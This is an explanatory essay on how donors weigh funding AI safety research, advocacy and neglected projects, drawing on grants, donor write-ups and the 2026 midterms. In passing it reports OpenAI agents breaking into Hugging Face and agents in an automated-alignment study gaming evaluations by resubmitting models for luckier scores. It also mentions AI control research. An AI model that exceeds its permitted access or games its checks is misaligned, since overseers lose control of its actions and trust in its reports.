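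Some companies pay for outside research. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a programme run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The project has raised £27 million and made its first 60 awards. Investors sometimes take over from donors. Theorem, which develops ways to check that AI-written code is correct, was a research non-profit when Coefficient supported it and is now a start-up backed by the investment firm Y Combinator.

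Berger replies that companies would not pay for everything. Asked in Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) whether safety infrastructure such as Redwood would exist without donors, he said it "clearly would not". He added, of the companies, that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". Berger is defending his own grants, but his point about independence is sound. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an investigator that depended on OpenAI's money would have been much less credible than Redwood.

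The subsidy objection is therefore much stronger against some research than against the rest. Companies have strong reason to fix a chatbot that flatters its users or invents facts, because customers notice. They have less reason to pay for a test that might delay a launch, for work on a failure that has not yet harmed their business, or for a result that competitors can use for free. A donor worried about subsidies could fund this second kind of research and leave the first to the companies.

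Coefficient Giving notes with some pride that alumni of the MATS training programme make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the biggest AI companies. Donors who trust those companies see this as putting careful people where the decisions are made, while donors who don't trust them see it as charity paying to train the companies' workforce.

### Whether anyone uses the findings

A second objection is that nobody has to use what researchers discover. Managers may ignore a safety method that slows their company down unless the law requires it. Some campaigners go further and urge donors to stop funding research altogether.

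Coefficient can point to research that people have used. It paid for Cybench, a test of hacking ability by Percy Liang at Stanford, and supported LAB-Bench, a test of biological knowledge. Evaluators now use both to examine leading models before release. The AI Security Institute has taken up Redwood's early work on control, which aims to keep safety measures effective even when a model tries to get round them. Berger also expects regulators to eventually hire some of the experts whom donors support now.

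These examples show that companies and governments adopt good tests, but in none of them did a company hold back a model because of a result. OpenAI also called in Redwood voluntarily. The case for research depends on someone having the power to act on bad results, and its supporters seem to know this, since Coefficient backs some regulation and Longview supported American policy advocacy in 2025. They disagree with the campaigners mostly about how much funding each approach should get.

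### What a research dollar buys now

Some safety research has become much cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find fixes for known faults in AI models. They chose ten faults that researchers can already measure with public tests, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small open model and sharing their results. The agents never saw the test questions, and the experimenters kept one further test entirely secret.

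The agents' leading method improved the model on the secret test for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

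An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours therefore cost about $960, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200 and produced a single idea. The $960 excludes the chips used to train the models and the work of building the experiment.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers got one attempt, with no chance to revise it, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150, which favours lucky results. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved safety and preserved the model's general ability. Researchers would normally respond to such a result by adjusting the method and trying again. The study shows that repeated trial and error by agents beat a single attempt by experts, but it did not test how the experts would do with the same number of tries.

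A second comparison is more worrying for anyone who funds researchers to think up fixes. Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea did no better than thirty in which they chose their own direction. But the agents still relied heavily on earlier human work, and 98% of their methods for reducing flattery built on an approach that people had already published. On flattery, the agents closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score with a literature review and 21% without one, though this rests on one run of each kind.

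Good tests mattered too. When agents worked towards a single test, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. The experimenters also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

The study gives donors less reason to pay people to invent fixes for faults that good tests already measure. AI companies can develop such fixes themselves and have begun to. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its safety score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The study also gives donors more reason to fund what AI agents depend on for this work, such as new tests, published research, computing power and people who can spot cheating.

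This doesn't show that donors can replace safety researchers in general with AI agents. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of safety research consists of tasks with no clear measure of success, on which human judgement is also unreliable. One such task is deciding whether a laboratory result is evidence about a far more powerful system. An agent trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss, so its work could look convincing and still be wrong.

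Combining many results can also lead researchers to underestimate risk. Suppose two safety tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 1% of the time. If they share the same mistaken assumption, both may miss it as much as 10% of the time, ten times the rate that someone assuming independence would expect. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to grow as AI agents do more of the research, because copies of one model share the same training and may repeat the same errors.

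Irving is a co-author of that paper, and Resolution is partly an attempt to get round the problem. It plans to automate some of the theory of alignment, where it sees more ways to check an answer than in work aimed at raising test scores. A computer can check a proof, but people still have to judge whether the theorem describes a real AI system. The $160 million pays for both researchers and computing power, which fits the evidence better than paying for either alone. The risk of shared errors also gives donors a reason to fund several independent groups. A second team that checks a safety assessment with different methods and a different AI model may be worth more than another hundred studies by copies of the first.

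## The case for advocacy, regulation and slowing AI down

Advocates of regulation want somebody to have the power to act when research produces a bad result. An AI company that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals, so each has a reason to carry on. A law can stop all of them at once. A pause would also give researchers more time, so even a donor who believes in research might fund a campaign first.

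Katja Grace founded AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since the mid-2010s. Her *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) lists ten points on which she differs from many of her colleagues. The first is that people worry far too much about getting regulation exactly right, since too much would delay some benefits but too little could kill everyone. She expects badly designed rules mostly to slow AI down by accident, which she would welcome. She sees no need for a plan before a pause, because another decade would let people understand current models better and take the danger more seriously. She also thinks that making models slightly safer inside AI companies is "not remotely competitive with raising the alarm", because a small improvement will not prevent a loss of control if today's methods are far from good enough. A forum post titled *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*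 had appeared by April 2026.

Grace is right that the stakes are lopsided, but the value of a campaign also depends on its chance of success.

In his published priorities, Jaan Tallinn wants governments to certify datacentres that hold dangerous amounts of computing power, limit how fast the largest models can run and make developers liable for harm. He would require a committee representing the public to agree before anyone takes a very large risk with AI, and he wants a way to shut AI down worldwide in an emergency. Most of these are ways to slow or stop AI later, so a donor can support them without thinking that AI should stop today. Tallinn has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026). The fund also supports technical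 research at FAR.AI, so his giving goes beyond his published priorities. He also helped found the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

### How one donor chose

Michael Dickens, an individual donor, publishes his reasoning in unusual detail. He moved his giving to AI policy in 2024 and reviewed the decision in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025).

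In 2024 he began by comparing policy with technical research. His middle guess was that making AI safe would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. On this view, an extra dollar matters only if total spending ends up close to the amount needed, just as one vote matters only in a tie. He was very unsure of both figures, so research still had some chance of being enough. In his rough model, policy was about three times as valuable per dollar as research, and more than 1,000 times as valuable on gloomier assumptions. Research came out ahead only if it had close to an even chance of solving the problem without government help.

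Dickens had already chosen policy when he built the model, so the model is better evidence of what his view depends on than of whether it is right. The result depends heavily on the threshold. If returns diminish gradually instead, research can be worth funding long before spending reaches $100 billion. Dickens had also become more hopeful about politics. SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, won wide support in 2024 before the governor vetoed it.

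He was less sure about choosing advocacy over policy research. He thought there was a 70% chance that the gap between no regulation and mediocre regulation was bigger than the gap between mediocre and good regulation. He was 90% confident that advocacy was more short of money than policy research, but saw only a 50% chance that a law to slow AI would be easy to write.

Dickens then spent an hour or two on each of 28 organisations, looking for groups that try to persuade policymakers, focus on extinction risk, work on American policy and need money. Only the Center for AI Policy, Palisade Research and PauseAI US met all four conditions. He admired the Future of Life Institute's pause letter but thought its $400 million endowment was enough. He rejected the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, because most of its work seemed unrelated to extinction and some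 of it might help the American military use AI.

| Group | Main work | Dickens in 2024 | Dickens in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety and Governance Fund | Testing which messages about AI risk persuade people | First choice | No new gift; unsure the work can grow |
| PauseAI US | Protests, lobbying and letters to Congress | Second choice, $30,000 | First choice, $40,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | Lobbying Congress with a draft bill | Third choice | Closed that year |
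| Palisade Research | Showing policymakers what AI can do | Fourth choice | Still a favourite |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Campaigning for a halt | Fifth choice | Liked it more |
| ControlAI | Lobbying against superintelligent AI | Would fund with more money | Favourite among groups that cannot offer a tax deduction |

Dickens gave the most money in 2024 to PauseAI US, his second choice, because he did not want to supply too much of his first choice's small budget. He had planned to give his first choice $5,000 but gave it $10,000.

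By 2025 he was more confident that peaceful protests work, after reading the research on them. He had also come to see a pause as the best answer to other problems, such as misuse or an AI that serves people well but treats animals badly. He had noticed that PauseAI US ran letter-writing campaigns, which he thought might be its most important work. He also trusted other people in the field less, because groups that had seemed devoted to preventing extinction had gone on to do unrelated or harmful things.

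Dickens does not expect the campaign for a pause to succeed. He puts the risk of catastrophe at around 50% and calls advocating a global ban "less bad than anything else I've heard". Protests had produced no very visible results in the previous year, which he counted as weak evidence against them. He thinks most of their value lies in a small chance that they grow very large, perhaps after an accident frightens the public. PauseAI US, his favourite grant, is therefore a long shot of the kind Holden Karnofsky defended, although no large funder supported it at the time.

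### Good ideas that nobody promotes

The director of the Center for AI Policy counted about three researchers for every advocate working on American AI policy, and thought the ratio should be reversed. Members of Congress have little time and tend to take up proposals that arrive as finished text, with somebody to explain them. The director calls a proposal that stays in an academic paper "orphaned".

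The director listed eleven such orphaned proposals in 2025. One was a 2020 proposal from GovAI for AI companies to promise to share any enormous profits with humanity. GovAI had suggested how much they should share at each level of profit, but nobody had written the clause a company would add to its charter. Another was an emergency hotline between governments for AI incidents. Nobody had worked out who would answer it or how they would recognise a faked voice.

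Writing a model bill led the Center to work out which department should run its proposed new office, because people in Congress kept asking. The Center learned that NIST, the American standards agency, did not want to enforce rules, and concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office. Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same solution in December 2024.

A surplus of policy ideas can also be healthy, because some that look promising turn out to be impractical or harmful, and many should be discarded before anyone drafts a bill. But a profit-sharing clause that nobody has written has not been tested. Someone has to draft it, show it to a company's lawyers and hear their objections, and advocates are more likely than academics to do that.

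Some advocacy now has much more money. Political groups that want tighter rules spent $44.4 million on the 2026 midterms, but local organising and protest have gained less. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety. Gates founded a grassroots group and so has a stake in the claim, but the sums support it. PauseAI US recently had a staff of three and a budget of about $440,000 a year. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was $160 million, more than 360 times that budget.

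### Polarisation and lost goodwill

The most common worry about advocacy is that AI safety will become a partisan cause. If Republicans come to see it as a Democratic project, they may vote against bills they would otherwise have supported and repeal any that pass. There are already signs of this. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertising about holding technology companies to account, and presents that message as a winning one for Democrats. The damage may reach groups that try to stay neutral. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), an evaluator for the grant platform reports hearing that people in politics treat bipartisan organisations as Democratic.

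Garrison (2026) replies in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* that a popular issue makes the politicians who adopt it look better, and that their support does not hurt the issue. Donald Trump retreated on tariffs under fierce partisan criticism because they were unpopular. Donors can also fund groups on the right, and few will refuse the money, since companies routinely give to both parties.

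The tariff example shows that criticism can make a president drop an unpopular policy. It is weaker evidence that a party will pass a law its opponents have campaigned for. Most Americans have long favoured limits on carbon emissions, but the parties still vote on opposite sides. Donors can reasonably want a popular movement while worrying about who leads it.

Advocacy could also lose the field its goodwill inside AI companies. Dickens heard a strong version of this objection in 2024, which held that the outcome might depend on a meeting where executives decide whether 10% or 20% of their most advanced AI systems should work on safety. If the executives associate safety with people who want to shut their companies down, they may choose the lower figure, and several new laws might not make up for it.

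Dickens answered that the argument works only if several strong assumptions are all true. Safety must be fairly easy to achieve, AI must improve slowly enough for the meeting to matter, and friendliness must be the best way to persuade executives. He also doubted that goodwill had achieved much so far. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, whose leaders later complained that they never got it. But he accepted that he had collected cases where working from the inside failed and overlooked cases where it succeeded. Abraham Lincoln, for example, could help end slavery only after winning office in a government that enforced it.

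Some donors fear that a clumsy campaign will embarrass everyone who works on AI risk, so they prefer research as a safe choice. Grace thinks they misjudge the odds, because incompetent researchers can embarrass the field too and she sees few cases where publicity did more harm than good. But the risk is real. In November 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from an activist. Dickens gives only to groups that protest peacefully and don't block roads or offices. This reduces the risk, but outsiders may still confuse one group with another.

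### Bad laws and powerless politicians

A hurried law could protect the biggest companies from competition, push development to countries with weaker rules, or stay in force after it is no longer needed. Strict rules can also hold back a technology with obvious benefits, as they did in the United States, where they helped to stop most new construction of nuclear power plants for decades.

Dickens takes the example seriously but thinks waiting for a careful law is worse. If the wait raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point, he would prefer a cruder law now, because he does not think its economic damage would be even 1% as bad as extinction. Grace expects people to restart AI after a pause because its benefits are too great to forget. Nuclear power is evidence against this, but it also shows that governments can hold back a profitable technology, which critics of a pause often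 doubt.

Another objection is that advocates spend their time on the wrong politicians. The *Lightcone Commons* evaluator passed over several groups that other evaluators liked, because the groups seemed to be talking to politicians who were unlikely to get a law passed. The evaluator prefers lobbyists who work with the administration, have the respect of Republicans or can get AI companies to listen.

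Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote the morning after the midterms that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats in the new Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Persuading Trump to sign may be easier. A donor who accepts this reasoning should favour lobbyists with Republican contacts over those who collect sympathetic statements from Democrats.

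Campaigners reply that public pressure changes what politicians can deliver. Grace points out that powerful people also form their opinions by listening to others, so a campaign can influence them without picking the right senator in advance. The objection is stronger against private lobbying, which depends entirely on reaching the right people. Even the evaluator, who sent 17% of the money to advocacy and 53% to policy, worried about having been too cautious and is now looking for advocacy groups to trust.

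### Whether protests and lobbying work

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people protest most where opinion is already changing. Economists studying the conservative Tea Party rallies of April 2009 dealt with this problem by comparing places where rain kept people at home with places that stayed dry, since the weather was unrelated to politics. The dry places had bigger rallies and gave Republicans more votes the following year.

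In April 2025, Dickens reviewed the strongest studies of protests and found better evidence that they help than he had expected, though the evidence on disruptive protests, such as blocking roads, was mixed. The good studies covered nationwide movements. He could not find reliable evidence on small protests like those of PauseAI US, but he suspects that they help too. A donor to PauseAI US is therefore betting either that small protests work like large ones or that the group's protests will grow.

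Lobbying is even harder to assess. Dickens notes that most of the information comes from lobbyists, who have an incentive to exaggerate. In May 2025 PauseAI US organised letters against a proposal to bar American states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate later removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1, but many other groups had also opposed it, and the margin was too large for any single campaign to have decided the vote.

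California offers a more encouraging case. Its governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53 the next year. The advocacy group Encode co-sponsored both bills. A failed bill can evidently help a later one pass, although Dickens considers SB 53 much too weak to prevent extinction.

The Center for AI Policy sought $1.6 million for 2025, raised far less and closed that year. Its director complained that funders had never explained what results they expected, such as how many bills the Center should have helped to edit or how many officials it should have met. Without such a standard, the closure is poor evidence that its lobbying had failed. It does show how vulnerable an advocacy group is when a few funders can end its work. A lobbying group that closes also loses contacts that took years to build.

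### What the 2026 midterms showed

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent $72.3 million on the midterms. The main industry network, Leading the Future, launched with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others to support opponents of AI regulation. By October, it had received no new donations in the latest quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that industry groups were changing tactics after a backlash from both parties.

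Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it chose to contest. Hashim, writing in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, judged that safety groups had been very successful and industry groups had failed. He expects members of Congress to be less afraid of industry money and thinks a strong AI law will probably pass in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models.

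The results reflect party more than AI. Outside Leading the Future's safe seats, Gage names 13 candidates backed by that network or by Public First, the safety network that Anthropic helped to fund. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future backed the Democrat, who won, and Public First backed the Republican. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, also found that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.

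Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, paid for campaigns against politicians they considered too close to the AI industry. Gage counts 11 targets, all of whom lost. One senator was targeted by both groups, so the count covers ten people. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

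Local votes on datacentres are better evidence of what people think, because the question wasn't tied to a candidate or party. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 cases. But people can oppose a datacentre because of noise or electricity prices without fearing extinction. Tech Oversight also found that campaign advertising mostly linked technology companies to the cost of living and corruption. Slowing AI down can clearly be popular, but voters may lose interest if their bills fall.

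Donors cannot learn from one election how much each dollar of campaign spending achieves. They would need to spend in some districts and not in similar ones, preferably chosen at random, over several elections. Hashim's forecast of a strong law offers an earlier test of whether the results changed anything in Congress, but even a new law would not show which group's spending had helped.

### What the law allows donors to fund

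Two donors who both want a pause may have to support different groups because of American tax law. The names in the table come from sections of the tax code.

| Recipient | Can the donor deduct the gift? | Lobbying | Elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, or 501(c)(3) | Yes | Limited | Must not support or oppose candidates |
| Social welfare group, or 501(c)(4) | No | No limit | Allowed if it is not the main activity |
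| Candidate or ordinary PAC | No | Not its purpose | Allowed, with a cap on each gift |
| Super PAC | No | Not its purpose | Unlimited, but independent of candidates |

Many charities use a formula that lets them spend up to 20% of their first $500,000 on lobbying, and a smaller share of anything above that. A charity with PauseAI US's budget of $440,000 could spend $88,000 on lobbying. It could use up to a quarter of that, $22,000, to ask the general public to contact legislators about a bill. A demonstration for a pause does not count as lobbying if it takes no position on particular legislation. A report that favours a policy does not count either, provided it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves.

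The tax deduction makes charities cheaper to support than political groups. If a donor saves 35 cents in tax for each dollar given, a $100,000 gift to a charity costs the donor $65,000. For the same cost, a political group would receive only $65,000, so it has to do about one and a half times as much good per dollar to be the better choice.

Money already in a donor-advised fund cannot go to political work. Dickens keeps most of his charitable money in such a fund, so he could give $40,000 from it to PauseAI US but not to ControlAI's political work. Many Anthropic employees will be in the same position. An employee who put shares into a donor-advised fund could not use that money to support a candidate, while a colleague who kept their shares could, even if the two agreed on everything about AI.

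The caps on gifts to candidates and ordinary PACs give small donors a role that a large foundation cannot take over. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a well-funded lobbying group, told Dickens that its PAC depends on small donors for this reason. Foreign citizens who are not permanent residents may not pay for American election campaigns, even through a super PAC, but they can give to American charities.

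## The case for giving where the largest funders do not

Large foundations have to leave political campaigns to individual donors, and some donors look for similar gaps everywhere. They think the largest funders already pay for most of the obviously good work on AI risk, and that a new donor achieves more by finding good work those funders miss or refuse. Because this view does not favour any one kind of work, it can lead one donor to fund a protest group and another to fund a lone philosopher.

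### What a gift changes

The reasoning starts from a grant's counterfactual effect, or what changes because of it. If others would have paid for the same work, a donor's gift mainly frees their money for something else. Call the chance of that *q*. Then:

value of a gift = (1 − *q*) × value of the group + *q* × value of what the freed money buys

Suppose a donor rates a famous laboratory 10 and an obscure one 6. There is an 80% chance that others would fund the famous laboratory without the donor, and a 10% chance that they would fund the obscure one. If the donor funds a laboratory that others would have funded, their money goes instead to something the donor rates 4.

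- Famous laboratory: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2
- Obscure laboratory: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8

The donor is right to choose the lower-rated laboratory. The famous one does better work, but it would probably do that work without the gift.

The result is close and depends on guesses about other people's plans. The famous laboratory becomes the better choice if the chance that others would fund it is below 70%, or if the freed money would buy something rated 5. Two donors who agree on each laboratory's rating can therefore fund different ones if only one of them expects a large foundation to fund the famous one.

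A donor's opinion of the other funders matters too. A donor who thinks those funders' next grant would do harm should assign a negative value to the money their own gift frees up. If that value is −2, a gift to the famous laboratory is worth 0.4 and a gift to the obscure one 5.2. So the more a donor distrusts the large funders, the more reason they have to avoid anything those funders might pay for.

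### The gaps that Good Ventures left

Moskovitz and Tuna give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures, which Coefficient advises. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to leave a few areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving and, by default, not to enter new ones. Berger announced the decision and apologised to the grantees who lost money. He also wrote that relying so heavily on one funder was itself a risk, particularly for work on global catastrophes.

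The announcement named only one area, research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, which Good Ventures had not been funding and would not start to fund. Readers inferred others, including the welfare of wild animals and insects, and much of the rationalist community's work. Good Ventures was also selective about AI policy groups on the political right.

Later that year an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated how this affected work on AI risk. Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. The groups it would not fund, or would not fund fully, had access to only about a quarter of the money, and the evaluator guessed that they had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants.

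Some of these groups had nothing to do with the 2024 decision. More than 20 think tanks outside the United States did not want to seem under American influence. Most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, did not meet Open Philanthropy's standard. Open Philanthropy's staff were also short of time, so they could easily overlook an individual, an urgent request or a new organisation that needed less than $250,000. The evaluator suggested that small donors find such organisations early and refer the successful ones to Open Philanthropy.

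The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round, but gave more than $19 million because it saw so many good applicants. One reader of the evaluator's account sold $200,000 more in OpenAI shares than planned, to have money ready to give.

Gaps left by the largest funders can close quickly. In October 2025 Good Ventures said it would again consider research on the moral status of AI and a wider range of right-of-centre policy work. Moskovitz now also helps fund Lightcone Commons, which has its own evaluators. If Anthropic's staff begin giving in 2027, the chance that others would fund the obscure laboratory might rise from 10% to 60%. A gift to it would then be worth 4.8, less than a gift to the famous one. But the laboratory may close before then, as the Center for AI Policy did.

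### Why Moskovitz narrowed his giving

Good Ventures said it wanted fewer strategies, ones its leaders believed in and had the time and energy to follow. Moskovitz explained in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that every area he funds takes some attention and causes some worry, as well as using money, and that this burden is greater when he is not convinced the work is worthwhile. He gave insect welfare as an example. After long reflection he was still not convinced of its value, though he thought someone might yet persuade him, and he preferred that a donor who felt strongly about it take over.

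Moskovitz was also anxious about retribution for his political work in the United States, though in that case he believed in the work enough to continue. He wanted control over what his money supported, and disliked discovering that he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He thought the rationalist habit of judging ideas separately from their associations made room for such people.

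Handing the choice to someone else did not seem to solve the problem. A commenter suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent organisation and let it fund unpopular work. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible. This had already happened to him in San Francisco, where many people blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. He had not voted for Boudin, but in 2019 he had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin.

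These burdens fall on Moskovitz personally, so they are little evidence of how much good the work does. A less prominent donor could fund the same group without expecting a political attack or hours of argument online. Moskovitz agrees, and said he hoped other donors would support the areas he had left. He said he would even give up his seat on Open Philanthropy's board if more funders joined.

Good Ventures' *Speaking & Writing* describes a later essay in which he looks back on 15 years of giving and recommends humility over the search for perfect answers. Humility can equally justify leaving an area one does not understand or letting people who understand it spend the money, which was the arrangement he had grown tired of.

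### Habryka's criticism

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which lost Open Philanthropy's funding for everything except the LessWrong forum. He argued that Good Ventures was cutting funding for the strange, exploratory thinking that had made the field valuable. In his view, work on topics such as decision theory and wild animal suffering had attracted other large donors, including Tallinn, so without it the field would lose future donations as well as ideas. He also objected that Good Ventures seemed to be excluding a whole community instead of judging each project by its effect on AI risk.

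Moskovitz replied that he could not get to know everyone in the community, and had disagreed with the results of its work too often to trust it by default. He had first tried narrower cuts, but his impressions of projects when he funded them did not predict well enough which ones he would later regret. He also suggested that Habryka treat the decision as evidence of how these ideas look to people whose support he wants.

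Moskovitz and Habryka also disagreed about what other donors wanted. Moskovitz had seen the movement become less appealing to them and thought its spread into more and more areas was partly to blame. Habryka thought that breadth had attracted them. Each was speaking from experience of particular people, and they may both be right, because donors drawn by the philosophy are unlikely to want the same things as donors drawn by malaria nets. Another commenter pointed out that most of the bad press had concerned areas Good Ventures still funded, such as AI risk. That weakens the case for cutting areas to protect the movement's reputation, though Moskovitz said reputation was only one of his concerns.

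Habryka's most practical complaint was that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building alternatives to itself. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a system meant to help more donors give to the field, and Open Philanthropy declined to fund either. One commenter thought this reasonable because Tallinn was already backing the work and money from Open Philanthropy would not have made it more independent. Moskovitz was more sympathetic and accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time. He had thought the field was gaining more large donors when money arrived from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

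Habryka went further and called the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures "quite bad for the world". He had lost funding, so he was not a neutral judge, but he thinks the same of many people at Anthropic whom he respects. He believes they care about the right problem and may still be making it worse. Anyone who shares his view of the grants should assign a negative value to the money their gift frees for these funders, as in the example of the two laboratories.

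### Shares in AI companies

A funder's investments can also create gaps. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that in early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit, which their spokesman would not name, so that they would not profit personally from selling it. The stake was worth billions of dollars by the time Anthropic went public. Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

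The transfer removes the personal motive but may leave an institutional one. A charity that owns Anthropic shares can give away more when the company prospers, and a successful campaign for a pause would probably shrink the charity's budget. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn have much of their wealth tied to AI. Tallinn has nevertheless called for speed limits and off-switches, which would surely hurt the value of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation has a clearer conflict of interest. Its money comes from its stake in OpenAI, so it is unlikely to pay for a campaign to halt that company's work.

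*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues more broadly that the whole movement has grown too close to AI companies and that "humanists" should take the lead. Close ties are a reason for suspicion, but they don't show that any funder refused a good applicant to protect its shares. A foundation might turn down PauseAI US because of its investments or because it thinks protests do harm, and the rejection alone wouldn't show which. Donors with no stake in AI at least lack the financial motive, so they are natural supporters of groups that the companies would find hostile.

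Such donors would also be useful in a market crash, when several of the largest funders might have to cut their grants at the same time. A donor whose wealth was not in AI companies might then be one of the few still giving. In October 2026 Chen asked roughly five people how likely it was that leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One reported that Claude had estimated 10%, but would have guessed higher themselves. Another wondered whether money would be worth much less after such a crash anyway. That seems plausible if the crash came because AI had stopped improving, but less so if investors had paid too much for companies whose models were still advancing.

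### Mowshowitz's advice

Zvi Mowshowitz writes a blog about AI full time and has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) advises donors to give where they have local knowledge. Someone who knows a talented researcher personally can fund work that a foundation would never hear of, and the gift may persuade others to take the researcher seriously. He is most enthusiastic about projects that are hard to explain to institutions or do not fit a large funder's stated mission, provided the donor understands them.

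Mowshowitz also recommends giving money to exceptional individuals without conditions. Applying for grants takes time, and people who must keep justifying themselves tend to choose work that is easy to justify. He has benefited from such support himself, as anonymous donors fund his blog without trying to influence it. He would also reward past work, and gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and risked most of his wealth to keep the right to criticise it, then started the AI Futures Project. But by late 2025 that project had enough money for the medium term, so Mowshowitz listed it as needing no more for now.

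Mowshowitz wants donors to look for neglected work, but he warns them not to think only about what the next dollar would do, because that rewards charities for putting their best work at risk. Suppose a charity has $1 million and two projects that cost $1 million each, a vital one worth 10 and a minor one worth 3. If the charity funds the vital project first, a new donor's $1 million adds only 3. If it funds the minor project and then announces that the vital one will close, the same donation would seem to add 10.

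Insisting on being the funder of last resort causes a similar problem. If two donors each see an 80% chance that the other will save a group, both may decline to give. In the example of the two laboratories, *q* describes what other people will do, but those people may be making the same calculation about the donor. Mowshowitz calls this behaviour "defecting", a term from game theory for taking advantage of other people's cooperation. Donors can avoid the problem by agreeing on how to share the cost.

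He also advises people planning a large gift to do research in proportion to its size, and people giving a little not to let the research stop them. Employees of AI companies, he says, should compare notes with colleagues they trust, be wary of leaving every decision to large institutions, and expect people to start befriending them for their money. According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund largely so that he could honestly tell people he did not control the decisions.

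Mowshowitz's own recommendations show how hard it is to separate knowledge from friendship. His first choice is Lightcone Infrastructure, and he discloses that he has known its staff for years and sits on the board of its former parent organisation. The first entry in his guide is Balsa Research, which he founded and which works mainly to repeal an American shipping law. In *Giving Tuesday*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks for $650,000 for Balsa but does not renew the guide, because he had no time. He sensibly tells readers to rely on their own judgement rather than his, but readers without contacts in the field have little besides his recommendations to guide them.

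### Betting on personal judgement

Richard Ngo, a researcher who used to work at OpenAI, gave away $360,000 of his own money and $100,000 of Manifund's in 2025. He had sold some OpenAI shares for the first time, and his personal giving was more than ten times that of any earlier year. Ngo (2025) writes in *My 2025 donations (so far)* that he at first gave partly on behalf of the whole AI safety community, supporting things he thought somebody ought to fund. He now prefers to back work he is unusually excited about.

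| Recipient | Sum | Ngo's later view |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $100,000 | Still keen, but more doubtful about conferences |
| Sahil, a theorist | $100,000 | A bet on his own taste in research |
| Apart Research, which runs research hackathons | $100,000 | Would give less, perhaps $50,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems research group | $50,000 | A bet on his own taste |
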